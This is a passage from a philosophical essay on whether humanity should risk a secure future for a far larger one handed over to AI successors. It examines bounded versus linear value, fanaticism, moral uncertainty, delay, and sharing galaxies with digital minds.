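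Kosonen's general proof uses an even chance of gaining or losing the same amount of welfare. If v never ranked such a gamble below the status quo, however much welfare other people had, each step up in welfare would add at least as much value as the step before, and v would have no ceiling. If v never ranked it above the status quo, v would have no floor, by similar reasoning. So if v has both a ceiling and a floor, its ranking of the gamble must change with other people's welfare, even though the gamble is the same for the person who takes it.

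### How Alice and Bob can reply

Alice thinks each extra unit of good adds less value, while Bob thinks goodness is linear but dislikes risk, so the objection affects them differently. Alice has to deny that an outcome twice as good for everyone is twice as good overall. On her view, a world where all ten people have 2 units is only a third better than one where they all have 1. This is an odd result with so few people, but it is part of the view she already holds.

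Bob agrees that the better world is twice as good and that the gamble has the higher expected goodness, 12 against 10. He refuses it for the group only because of his attitude to risk, which the people who bear the risk may not share. If he applies x/(x + 10) to the total, he refuses even if each of them would apply the same curve to her own welfare and accept. If he weights probabilities by p² instead, his choice can still differ from theirs. Bob and the ten people would all refuse the shared gamble, but if each person had a separate, independent 60 per cent chance of 2 units, Bob would value the ten gambles together at 10.3 and accept them, while each person would value her own at 0.72 and refuse.

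People who evaluate prospects ex post reject ex ante Pareto itself. They first ask how good each possible outcome would be as a whole, then take account of probabilities. Ex ante Pareto considers each person's prospects separately, so its verdict does not depend on whether everyone would lose together. Jones's model also considers people separately, so it equates a 10 per cent chance of extinction with the certain death of a tenth of the population. If the chance of extinction is worse, it is still worse when everyone also gets some trivial benefit, but ex ante Pareto implies the opposite.

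This reply fits v well. If the ten people's chances were independent, a total of zero would be very unlikely, and v would favour the gambles by 0.54 to 0.50. It ranks the gambles lower only when all ten people share the same fate, as everyone would in a handover that could cause extinction. Kosonen points out that ex post prioritarianism, a respectable view that gives extra weight to the worse off in each outcome, violates the principle too.

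Ex ante Pareto has even less force in the choice between S and L, because the two futures contain different people. The principle favours a prospect only if it is worse for nobody. A handover that replaces humanity is worse for people who would otherwise have lived good lives in S, even if it is better for the digital minds who would exist in L, so the principle does not favour the gamble. It is also unclear whether a mind that never exists misses out on anything.

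The charge has more force in Bostrom's case, where people alive today gamble on living for 1,400 years instead of 40. If the gamble is better for every one of them, a planner who refuses it because longer lives add little to total value is overriding them all. A better reason to refuse would be that the interests of people who would be born later if humanity survived also count.

### The problems of unbounded value

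Someone who sets no upper limit on value avoids these difficulties but has to accept recklessness, which many philosophers call fanaticism. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) gives an example from Bostrom, whose most conservative estimate of humanity's possible future implies that cutting extinction risk by one part in 10²⁴ would be better than saving 100,000 lives.

Kosonen imagines a worse case, in which Satan offers humanity a coin toss every fifty years. If the coin lands heads, he will create an immense number of happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain until the next offer. The chance that it will ever land heads is tiny, but he can make the prize large enough to compensate. Someone who values happy planets linearly accepts every time, and humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years.

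Hayden Wilkinson has nevertheless defended fanaticism with an argument that Russell sets out. Suppose someone denies fanaticism and so prefers a safe good to some long shot. Wilkinson shows that, if she is uncertain enough about how much good and bad existed elsewhere, the long shot combined with that background stochastically dominates the safe good combined with the same background. His example is the ancient Indus Valley, which archaeologists still know little about. She should then choose the long shot. But if a known amount of distant good never affects which option is better, she must choose the long shot now while knowing that she would switch back to the safe good whatever archaeologists found. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism.

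Russell replies that the argument's premises contradict each other. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and creates 2ⁿ happy lives if this takes n tosses. With linear value, each possible number of tosses adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite and the game is better than any result it could have. A separate game with the same rules plus one extra life stochastically dominates the ordinary game, so it must be better. But any result of this improved game is a finite number of lives, which is worse than playing the ordinary game. So whatever someone learned about the improved game's result, she would then prefer the ordinary game. Wilkinson's complaint about the Indus Valley was that research should not predictably reverse a preference, but fanaticism leads to the same kind of reversal.

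The reversal also costs money. Kosonen describes someone who holds the improved game and knows that, once she sees its result, she will pay $100 to swap it for a fresh ordinary game. She therefore pays $50 in advance to prevent the swap from being offered, even though she could have kept the improved game for free.

Bounded value avoids the reversal. With x/(x + k) and k = S, a St Petersburg game that pays 2ⁿ units has a value of 0.76, the same as about 3.2 units for certain, so a player who wins 4 would rather keep her winnings than trade them for another play. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require a ceiling on value. One of them, continuity, implies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, a small enough chance of A, with C otherwise, is worse than B. If value is linear and A is the St Petersburg game, this fails, because any chance of A, however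 small, has infinite expected value.

Bounded views have to deny Wilkinson's other premise, that a known amount of distant good never matters. This denial is the familiar complaint about distant populations, and Russell shows that linear views cannot fully avoid it either. Suppose that only the number of lives matters. Game W is the St Petersburg game, and games X and Y have the same odds but always create one life fewer, so W is better than either. If distant events never affect which option is better, then playing W both here and in a distant galaxy must be better than playing X here and Y there.

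But X and Y can depend on the same coin tosses as W, plus one extra toss that decides which of them creates a single life and which creates 2 × 2ⁿ − 1. Each has the right odds, and together they always create 2 × 2ⁿ lives, as many as two copies of W. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance and counts only lives therefore has to let distant galaxies matter in some cases. Russell does not conclude that fanaticism is false. He thinks every consistent view is strange and that it is too early to be confident in any of them.

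Someone who uses the exponential function can ignore distant civilisations, but Russell shows that she will also be reckless about large harms. She will accept a very bad future for certain to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently worse one.

### Infinite prizes and undefined expectations

Recklessness also leads to an obsession with infinity. If a tiny chance of some vast finite good is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite good must be better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. They can build a finite utopia or use the resources to look for infinite value. If they are reckless, they will probably give up the utopia and keep searching forever, growing more certain with each failure that they will find nothing.

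A prospect can have no expected value even if every possible outcome is finite. Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, considers the Pasadena game, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on with alternating signs. Multiplying payoffs by probabilities gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which can add up to any number depending on the order of its terms. The game therefore has no expected value, and neither does any prospect that includes even a small chance of it.

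Wilkinson argues that our evidence supports a similar distribution for the total value of the future. If he is right, a risk-neutral person who adds up the value of every life cannot rank any option above another. He keeps risk neutrality because he thinks a stronger version of expected value theory can compare such prospects, but he acknowledges that replacing linear value with a suitable curved function would also work.

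The curve needs a floor as well as a ceiling. With only a ceiling, the good outcomes in Wilkinson's distributions contribute a finite amount while the bad ones add up to minus infinity, so every option has the same infinitely bad expected value. Someone who adopted a ceiling to defend S, but rejected a floor because suffering should never stop mattering, could not say that S is better than any other option.

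### Whether it is timid to refuse L

These problems are good reasons to believe that value has a ceiling, but the break-even calculations showed that a ceiling can be far too high to protect S. So we can't tell from the labels "timid" and "reckless" who will refuse the gamble. Someone who uses ln(1 + x/k) with k = S counts as reckless, but she would risk S on a one-in-a-million chance only if the prize were about 2^1,000,000 times as large as S, a number with more than 300,000 digits.

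Dislike of long shots supports a somewhat lower ceiling. If it seems absurd to risk a flourishing galaxy on a one-in-a-million chance of L, k should be no more than about a million times S. But that does not justify refusing a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of success, because refusing it requires k to be less than about two thirds of S. Ignoring tiny probabilities, as Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century, doesn't help either, because a linear evaluator who ignores chances below 1 in 100,000 will still risk S on a 1 in 50,000 chance of L.

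The charge of timidity concerns tiny risks, so it does not fit most refusals of L. Suppose k is a forty-ninth of S, so that S has 98 per cent of all possible value. A person with this view refuses a handover with a 10 per cent chance of extinction, but she takes the devil's first two deals, which together exchange S for a 99.8 per cent chance of something a hundred times larger. She would refuse the first deal only if she thought that S had at least 99.9 per cent of all possible value. The view is meant for turning down risks as large as those the heads of AI companies have quoted.

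Her timidity shows in cases like the raffle, where a bounded view gives one life more weight than 9 × 10³² others because of where the lives fall on the curve. Beckstead and Thomas grant that intuitions about such large numbers may be unreliable, which weakens the case against both timidity and recklessness. Timidity is still a defect in the view, and a lower k makes it worse because the curve flattens sooner. Anyone who sets k low enough to protect S from a 1 per cent risk has to accept that no future, however large or happy, would justify a handover even if engineers cut its risk to 2 per cent.

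## Deciding when you are unsure which value function is right

Linear value and a ceiling on value both have serious problems, so a careful person may not be confident in either. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that value is bounded, with S at 0.8 of the ceiling, and a 30 per cent chance that it is linear. A handover has a 60 per cent chance of L and otherwise ends in extinction. She should refuse it if value is bounded and accept it if value is linear.

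She could act on whichever theory she finds most probable. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, object that her choice would then depend on how she counts theories. In their example, someone is 90 per cent sure of utilitarianism but divides that credence equally among ten versions of it, so he acts on egoism, which has 10 per cent. Similarly, if the woman spreads her 70 per cent credence in a ceiling over ten values of k, linear value becomes the theory she finds most probable.

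Acting on a favourite theory also ignores how much is at stake. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe Susan, who can divide a medicine between a human and a chimpanzee. She knows that dividing it would be slightly wrong, but each alternative is equally likely to be right or deeply wrong. Dividing the medicine seems sensible, although she is certain that it is not the best option. They recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory supports choosing it. One multiplies each option's choiceworthiness on each theory by one's credence in that theory, adds the results, and picks the option with the highest total.

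### Why the theories need a common scale

Weighting each theory's values by one's credence in it works only if the theories share a unit of value. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, compare a population of 4 people with an average welfare of 50 to one of 16 people with an average of 25. The average view favours the smaller population by 25, and the total view favours the larger one by 200. For someone with half her credence in each view, the larger population seems better. But multiplying all the average view's values by a million would make the smaller population come out far better, without changing how that view ranks anything.

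People have proposed several ways to choose the unit. One is to match two theories on a subject where they agree, such as how good it is to improve the life of someone already alive. Another is to ignore the theories' content and equalise a statistic, such as the difference in value between the best and worst outcomes. A third is to treat each theory as having many versions with different units, and divide one's credence among them.

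### How linear value swamps bounded value

Greaves and Ord show that the choice of unit often stops mattering when populations are large. Suppose people can become slightly better off by accepting a small extra risk of extinction. The expected loss on the total view grows without limit as the possible future population grows. The average view, the number-dampened views of Hurka and Ng, and views that count only certain people, such as those alive now, can favour taking the risk only by a limited amount. If the possible future population is large enough, the total view therefore determines the choice, however little credence it has.

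They compare the total view with a theory on which only existing people count in two cases, assuming that both theories place the same value on helping existing people. In the first, humanity can expect to last another million years with seven billion people per century, and the present generation can give up 0.1 per cent of its lifetime welfare to cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. The total view favours this sacrifice 99 times as strongly as the other theory opposes it, so about 1 per cent credence in the total view is enough to justify it. In the second, people accept a 10 per cent lower quality of life for a century to settle 100,000 planets, and a credence of 1 in 100 million in the total view is enough to justify the sacrifice.

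In both cases, the total view supports investing in humanity's future. In the choice between S and L, it supports gambling with that future. Let c be someone's credence in x/(x + k) and 1 − c her credence in linear value. The two functions are nearly identical for small futures if the linear one is x/k, so that is a natural way to match them. Her combined value function is then

c × x/(x + k) + (1 − c) × x/k.

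The second term is unbounded, so the whole function is too. Suppose k is a quarter of S and L is 20 billion times S. Someone certain of the bounded function has a p* of 0.80. If she gives it 99 per cent credence and linear value 1 per cent, p* falls to about 1 in a billion. She would refuse a handover with a 60 per cent chance of success only if her credence in linear value were below 1 in 240 billion.

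Some people will take this as a reason to reject the rule, and Greaves and Ord think that is sometimes right. For example, a minuscule credence that it is wonderful to set cats on fire for fun should not determine how anyone lives. But they think an honest enquirer should give views like the total view at least about 1 per cent credence, and they compare their own cases to insuring a house against an unlikely fire. They add that the total view overrides only mild preferences in those cases. This point is much weaker for a handover, where the total view favours risking a flourishing galaxy on odds of 1 in a billion.

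### Three views at one third each

Moorhouse and MacAskill work through an example with three views, each with a credence of one third. The first view is unbounded, the second has a ceiling and a floor, and the third has a ceiling but no floor. On every view, extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1.

They compare two options. The safety-focused option has a 5 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 90 per cent chance of a common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a dystopia. The last two rows of the table give the expected values of both options if the near-best future counts as the best feasible one and the dystopia as the worst.

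| | Unbounded | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |
| Safety-focused option | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Upside-focused option | 0.60 | 0.60 | −999.3 |

If these numbers already share a unit, a common-sense utopia is worth (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53, which makes it about as good as a 53 per cent chance of the best future with extinction otherwise. The safety-focused option also averages 0.53. The upside-focused option averages −333, which is far worse than extinction, and nearly all of that comes from the view that sets no lower limit on value.

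Setting extinction to 0 and the best future to 1 on every view assumes that the gap between them matters equally on all three. Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider equalising the variance, which divides each view's values by their standard deviation over some prior distribution of outcomes, so that a typical difference between outcomes counts the same on every view. An illustrative prior assigns probabilities of 10 per cent to the best future, 50 per cent to a common-sense utopia, 39.5 per cent to extinction and 0.5 per cent to the worst future.

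The pairwise method compares two views at a time. The unbounded view and the view with only a ceiling both count suffering linearly, so the worst future should be equally bad on both. If that future is worth −10,000, the best future is worth 10,000 on the unbounded view. The two bounded views assign the same value to every future better than extinction, so the best future stays at 1 on both.

| How the views are scaled | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
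|---|---|---|
| Same gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| Same variance, with the prior above | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Pairwise | 167 | 1,667 |

The numbers can only be compared within a row. These results match the conclusions that Moorhouse and MacAskill report. The first scaling strongly favours safety, equal variance favours it narrowly, and the pairwise method favours the upside by a wide margin.

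The verdict under equal variance depends heavily on the prior probability of dystopia. If the prior gives dystopia 1 per cent and extinction 39 per cent, the upside-focused option scores 0.75 against 0.64 for the safety-focused option. If the prior gives dystopia 0.1 per cent, the safety-focused option wins by 0.67 to 0.09. A lower prior probability of dystopia strengthens the case for caution because it shrinks the spread of values on the view without a floor, and the loss from a 10 per cent chance of dystopia is then very large relative to that spread.

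### Whether a bigger universe should change the weights

Under the scaling that protects S best, the weight a view gets can, strangely, depend on the size of the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that around the 1920s astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who sets the best feasible future at 1 on every view would have had to shrink all her other linear values to match. In a choice about a single planet, she would then have given the unbounded view less than a billionth of its earlier weight. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this absurd, and they reject scaling by the worst feasible future for the same reason.

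The pairwise method avoids the problem because it fixes the value of a given amount of suffering rather than the value of everything achievable. In the example, it makes a common-sense utopia worth 1 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on the others, so the views nearly agree about modest futures and disagree about vast ones, as someone who believes in a ceiling on value should expect. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that, among options better than extinction, unbounded views should probably count for more.

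S. has a possible reply. *Better Futures*, the collected essays by MacAskill that include this example, notes that someone with an unbounded view who did not know what the world was like would want the most influence in worlds where people could create far more value than in ours, and would accept very little influence here in return. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* describes the same idea as a deal. The part of a person that believes in total utilitarianism should have traded away its influence in this universe for influence in much larger ones, so perhaps that person should behave as if it had. The essay concedes that a total utilitarian may reject this argument, because nobody made the deal and she gets nothing for honouring it if the larger universes do not exist.

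### How much credence caution requires

The next table shows how much credence someone needs in a bounded view before she chooses caution, if the rest of her credence is in the unbounded view. It uses the values and the prior from the example. In the first choice, her bounded view has a floor, and she chooses between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a 60 per cent chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise.

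| How the views are scaled | Certain utopia over a 60% gamble | Safety over upside, with a floor | Safety over upside, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gap between extinction and the best future | 75% | 76% | 0.05% |
| Same variance | 80% | 82% | 56% |
| Pairwise | 99.997% | 99.997% | 85% |

The woman with 70 per cent credence in bounded value should therefore accept the 60 per cent gamble on every scaling in the table, though only just on the most protective one. If the gamble's chance of success were 50 per cent, she would refuse it on the scaling that fixes extinction and the best future, because 62.5 per cent credence in bounded value would then be enough to justify refusing.

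The low figures without a floor come from the weight of suffering and are little guide to the effect of diminishing value. When neither option risks a dystopia, a bounded view without a floor gives much less protection under equal variance. The credence needed to refuse the 60 per cent gamble rises from 80 per cent to above 99.98 per cent, because the huge disvalue of the worst future makes every difference between good futures tiny by comparison.

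### Letting theories vote

A different approach gives each theory a share of the decision, whatever it implies about the stakes. Bostrom (2009) proposed imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, though he called the idea a metaphor and said it was a bit under-determined. In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates bargain and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to make concessions to small minorities. The option with the most votes actually wins, so the choice is not left to chance.

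If the delegates strike no deals and can choose only between S and the gamble, they will choose S whenever credence in bounded value is above 50 per cent, however large L is. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, the safety-focused option would win two thirds of the votes.

The parliament can also choose compromises that maximizing expected choiceworthiness rules out. Suppose one option scores 1 on the first theory and 0.1 on the second, another scores 0.1 and 1, and a third scores 0.5 on both. Whatever weights the theories get, one of the first two options averages at least 0.55, so the third never has the highest average. Delegates who fear losing the vote might still agree on the third.

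Humanity could also lose S if the delegates bargain. A delegate who believes in linear value thinks almost nothing matters compared with L, so she would trade her votes on every other question for support on the handover. The delegates who believe in a ceiling would lose only 0.2 of the maximum by accepting a 60 per cent gamble, and they might agree if they got their way on everything else.

One could forbid such deals by holding a separate vote on each question, but Newberry and Ord show that this causes other problems. Separate votes can lead to a series of decisions that every delegate thinks worse than another available series. Votes between pairs of options can also form a cycle. If a third of the delegates rank three options A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and the rest rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Putting every decision of a lifetime into one vote would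 solve both problems, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord think intransitivity is almost unavoidable for any method that keeps high-stakes theories from dominating, for the same reason that theories of risk must be reckless, timid or intransitive.

They also suggest exploring timid rules for moral uncertainty. The simplest would limit how much more one theory's stakes can count than another's. With a limit of ten to one, a person needs 91 per cent credence in bounded value to refuse a gamble that linear value overwhelmingly favours. With a limit of a hundred to one, she needs 99 per cent. Neither theory determines what the limit should be, and once the stakes reach the limit, a larger prize has no effect on the decision.

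A limit can also leave S less safe. In Greaves and Ord's extinction case, someone has 5 per cent credence in the total view and 95 per cent in the theory that counts only existing people. She should make the 0.1 per cent sacrifice to protect the next million years, because the total view favours it 99 times as strongly as the other theory opposes it. With a limit of ten to one, the total view's weight falls to 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, against 0.95 for the other theory, so she should not make the sacrifice.

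## Considering delay and shared futures

So far, we have assumed a final choice between S and L, in which people either keep S forever or hand everything over. In practice, they could also decide later, or keep part of the universe for humans and give successors the rest.

### What a delay costs

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how much good people lose by settling space later than they could. He assumes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. Each star could power about 10⁴² computer operations per second, and simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could support 10³⁸ human minds at once. A century of delay therefore means about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ for every second. If people stay biological, with ten billion around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

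Bostrom concludes that a total utilitarian should put safety before speed, even though this argument seems to favour haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1 per cent of them, which is as bad as adding one percentage point to the chance of never settling them. He says a one-point reduction in existential risk is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. His calculation was about the loss from expanding late, though many people now use his phrase for the loss from never expanding, according to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*.

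The next table shows how much value various losses remove, as a share of the value of L. It uses Bostrom's rate of 1 per cent per 10 million years, with L at 20 billion galaxies and k = S = 1.

| Loss | Linear value | x/(x + k) |
|---|---|---|
| A century of delay | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 10 million years of delay (1% of resources) | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 99% of resources | 0.99 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Everything | 1 | 1 |

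Suppose that waiting would raise the chance of a successful handover from 90 to 91 per cent. For that improvement, someone who values galaxies linearly should be willing to lose up to 1.1 per cent of the reachable galaxies, while someone with the bounded function should be willing to lose all but 90 of them.

Yet on both views, a century's delay is worth accepting if it makes success even slightly more likely, so people can favour waiting without claiming that value levels off. The two views differ more over delays that might never end. In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom warns that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban. On the linear view, a 1 per cent chance of this means an expected loss of 1 per cent of the value of success, the same as from waiting 10 million years. If S is secure and has 80 per cent of the value of L, the expected loss is at most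 0.2 per cent.

Waiting can also add risks, and a ceiling on value does not reduce them. If humanity has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying out each year, a century's wait adds a risk of about 1 per cent. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire includes development moving to less scrupulous groups, a build-up of computing power that makes later progress more sudden, and an enforcement apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. The last of these could ruin S.

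### What people could learn by waiting

Research is worth more to someone whose decision it could change. Suppose a handover today has a 60 per cent chance of success, and S has 80 per cent of the value of L. A century of research is equally likely to show that the true chance is 95 per cent or 25 per cent. If people wait, and hand over only if the research shows 95 per cent, the expected value is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.875, taking L as worth 1. Keeping S whatever the research shows gives 0.8. Someone who values the future linearly would hand over even at 25 per cent, so the research is useful to her only if it also improves the odds.

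However, the evidence has to be precise enough. Bostrom models a series of safety tests in which a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of causing catastrophe. He notes that such tests usually can't distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, although they are better at exposing terrible systems. A person whose break-even probability is between 0.8 and 0.9 needs to make that distinction. A system with a 10 per cent risk is only 1.8 times as likely to pass five tests in a row as one with a 20 per cent risk.

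Most of the harm from waiting falls on people alive today. About 62 million people die each year, and an advanced AI might save many of them. When Bostrom counts only existing people and lets safety improve over time, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, except where the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. He favours moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing briefly, because researchers can learn fastest from the real system. He has not yet done the corresponding analysis for future generations. If v is bounded, the future loses very little value when a long delay makes it smaller, but this does not compensate the people who die in the meantime.

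### Keeping one galaxy and giving away the rest

Sharing the universe could remove much of the conflict between S and L. Suppose humans keep one galaxy, successors take the others, and k is a quarter of a galaxy. The value of this arrangement depends on whether we apply v to the total good or apply it to each civilisation separately and add the results.

| How value levels off | Humans alone | Successors alone | Both |
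|---|---|---|---|
| In the total | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Within each civilisation | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.80 |

If value levels off in the total across civilisations, successors add only 0.2 to a secure human galaxy, so people should let them in only if doing so adds less than a 20 per cent chance of losing everything. If value levels off within each civilisation, that limit rises to 56 per cent. But the second view gives little support to S, because L could consist of many civilisations. If each of its 20 billion galaxies held a separate civilisation worth 0.8, the break-even probability for a complete handover would again be 1 in 20 billion.

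On the first view, a human galaxy adds almost nothing once successors are flourishing everywhere else, so it is valuable mainly as insurance. Suppose the successors have a 60 per cent chance of flourishing. If humans are safe in their own galaxy whatever happens, sharing has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, which is better than both S and a complete handover. If a failed successor civilisation would also destroy the humans half the time, the value falls to 0.76, and keeping S is better. Sharing is worthwhile only if humans survive at least 62.5 per cent of the failures.

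Distance might protect them. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) suggests that a group holding a star system could plausibly defend it against a much stronger attacker, since targets are hard to hit across light years and a defender could surround itself with clouds of dust. That would help only once the two civilisations had settled in different places, and not during the handover, while they still shared the Earth.

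### Trades between people with different values

Differences in what people value can also make it easier to share the future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a society in which most people have common-sense views and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia while the minority filled every other accessible galaxy with as much welfare as possible. Both groups would get a future close to the best they could imagine.

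Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, apply the same idea to "super-beneficiaries", beings that gain far more well-being than humans from the same resources. Digital minds could fit this description because they would take few resources to run and copy, and might think thousands of times faster than people. For a total utilitarian, giving them 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent would be about 99.99 per cent as good as giving them everything. From an ordinary human perspective, it might still be more than 90 per cent as good as humans having everything. On the estimate of 20 billion galaxies, humans would get two million.

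Suppose each side has an even chance of imposing its favourite policy and thinks the other's favourite is practically worthless. Without a deal, each can expect about half of what it wants, so both should prefer the split. The total utilitarians should refuse it only if they are more than 99.99 per cent sure of winning, and the humans only if they are more than about 90 per cent sure.

If supporters of S can block a handover, they could offer to allow it in exchange for a century of safety research as well as a protected home galaxy. On the linear view, the century's delay would lose one ten-millionth of the value of L, and setting aside the galaxy would lose one 20-billionth. Even a very small increase in the chance of success would be worth more than both. The other side would lose so little because their values are linear, which is also why they are so willing to risk S.

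### When the deals fail

Trades work well between people with bounded views and people with linear views because each side cares little about what the other wants most. Forethought expects much smaller gains from trade between people with different linear views. If Annie and Bob both want to devote the universe to worship, but of different gods, neither can gain much by trading with the other. Either would do better trading with someone who mainly wants to protect nature. Some people with different linear views might still agree on a hybrid, such as a society whose members are both blissful, which hedonists want, and wise, which others value in itself.

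The people who buy the distant galaxies may not use them well, either. As everyone gets richer, resources should go to the people whose desire for more levels off most slowly, but those people might want to live for ever, own galaxies as collector's items or build shrines to themselves. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away only about 6 per cent of what their wealth could earn in a year, which is weak evidence that people would not spend a larger share of their wealth on others even if they became much richer.

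Threats are a more serious problem. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives up some of his resources. On a view that values goods and bads separately, if even a few threats were carried out, they could cancel most of the value of an otherwise excellent future. In the example with k at a quarter of a galaxy, one galaxy of suffering has a value of −0.8 if the curve for bads mirrors the curve for goods. Someone with such a view should therefore give up many galaxies for a reliable way to prevent threats. Forethought is unsure whether all sides would agree to a legal system that prevented them, or whether it would last.

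A deal also has to hold after one side becomes much stronger. Forethought expects superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts possible, which would help if the successors were bound by them from the start. Shulman and Bostrom show how quickly ordinary institutions could fail without such protection. Digital minds could copy themselves until they were the great majority of voters, and an equal basic income for everyone would then fall below what a human needs to live.

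Shulman and Bostrom suggest limits on copying, and argue that people would accept similar limits on themselves if they could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Another possibility is to create a large majority of happy digital minds who want to protect humans. But it may be wrong to design people so that they will consent to an arrangement, and Shulman and Bostrom do not treat such consent as settling the matter. The arrangement also wouldn't protect anyone if the designers failed to give the successors those values, which is one of the ways the original gamble could go wrong.

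### Whether survival is the only priority

The argument for S might seem to imply that people who care about the long-term future should work only on preventing existential catastrophes, which either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Bostrom called this priority "number one, two, three and four" for total utilitarians, and later proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb to maximise the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe.

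A low ceiling on value appears to support this rule. With k = S/4, S has a value of 0.8, a future a hundred times larger has 0.998, and L has practically 1. Almost any good future that lasts is then near the ceiling, so saving the future matters much more than improving it. On a linear view, the first two futures are worth almost nothing compared with L.

*Beyond Existential Risk* rejects Maxipok and divides the effect of an action into two parts:

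(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, K is the expected value of the future if we avoid it, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean without and with the action. In the paper's main example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1 per cent to 0, but its authoritarian rule would make the future 5 per cent less valuable for ever. If the future is otherwise worth 1, the first part is 0.01 and the second is −0.05. Following Maxipok would mean choosing the world government, even though it makes things worse overall.

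A ceiling can reverse this result if the government removes 5 per cent of the good in the future instead of 5 per cent of its value. For a future the size of S with k = S/4, the two options are nearly equal, at 0.7917 with the government and 0.7920 without it. With k = S/9, the option with the government is better, at 0.895 compared with 0.891. For a future the size of L, losing 5 per cent of the good lowers its value by less than 10⁻¹² with either value of k, so almost any reduction in extinction risk is worth more. But a person may think living under permanent authoritarian rule is bad in a way that a larger population cannot make up for, and the ceiling gives her no reason to ignore that.

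*Beyond Existential Risk* also objects that the ceiling must fall within a narrow range. It has to be low enough for most surviving futures to get close to it, but high enough that the world is not close to it already, or there would be little left to gain by surviving. This objection is weaker than it sounds. If S is a utopia of 10¹⁵ lives and k is a quarter of that, the 10¹¹ people born so far have produced at most 0.04 per cent of the maximum value, provided their lives were no better than those in S. Large numbers of happy aliens would change this, but they would also threaten the argument for S.

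Futures full of suffering are a stronger objection. The paper imagines a solar system full of beings in excruciating pain, and a technology that would either end their civilisation painlessly or make it ten times larger. If the larger civilisation is ten times as bad, creating the technology is right only if the chance of a painless end is above 90 per cent. If there is no limit to how bad a future can be, as Moorhouse and MacAskill also think, futures in which we survive can range from excellent to far worse than extinction. Reducing the harm in the bad ones could matter more than making survival slightly more likely. The same applies within a single future if several groups divide space between them, since one cruel group could do great harm even if the others were kind.

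Uncertainty about value weakens the case for Maxipok further. If L is worth 1 on both views, then for the woman with 70 per cent credence in bounded value and 30 per cent in linear value, S is worth 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, plus a negligible amount from the linear view. Turning S into L would add about 0.44, nearly as much as the 0.56 gained by saving S from extinction.

*Beyond Existential Risk* challenges the focus on survival by arguing that other things people do now could also matter in the distant future. It says that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and that the first division of space among rival groups might never change. It considers such a lock-in at least as likely this century as extinction. It therefore recommends postponing irreversible decisions, for example through a temporary ban on claiming resources in space.

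If only extinction had lasting effects, the right rule would be to maximise the chance that some civilisation originating from humans survives. That rule would give no reason to prefer S to L, because an AI civilisation that replaced humanity would count as a survivor. It wouldn't even prioritise making AI systems share human values.
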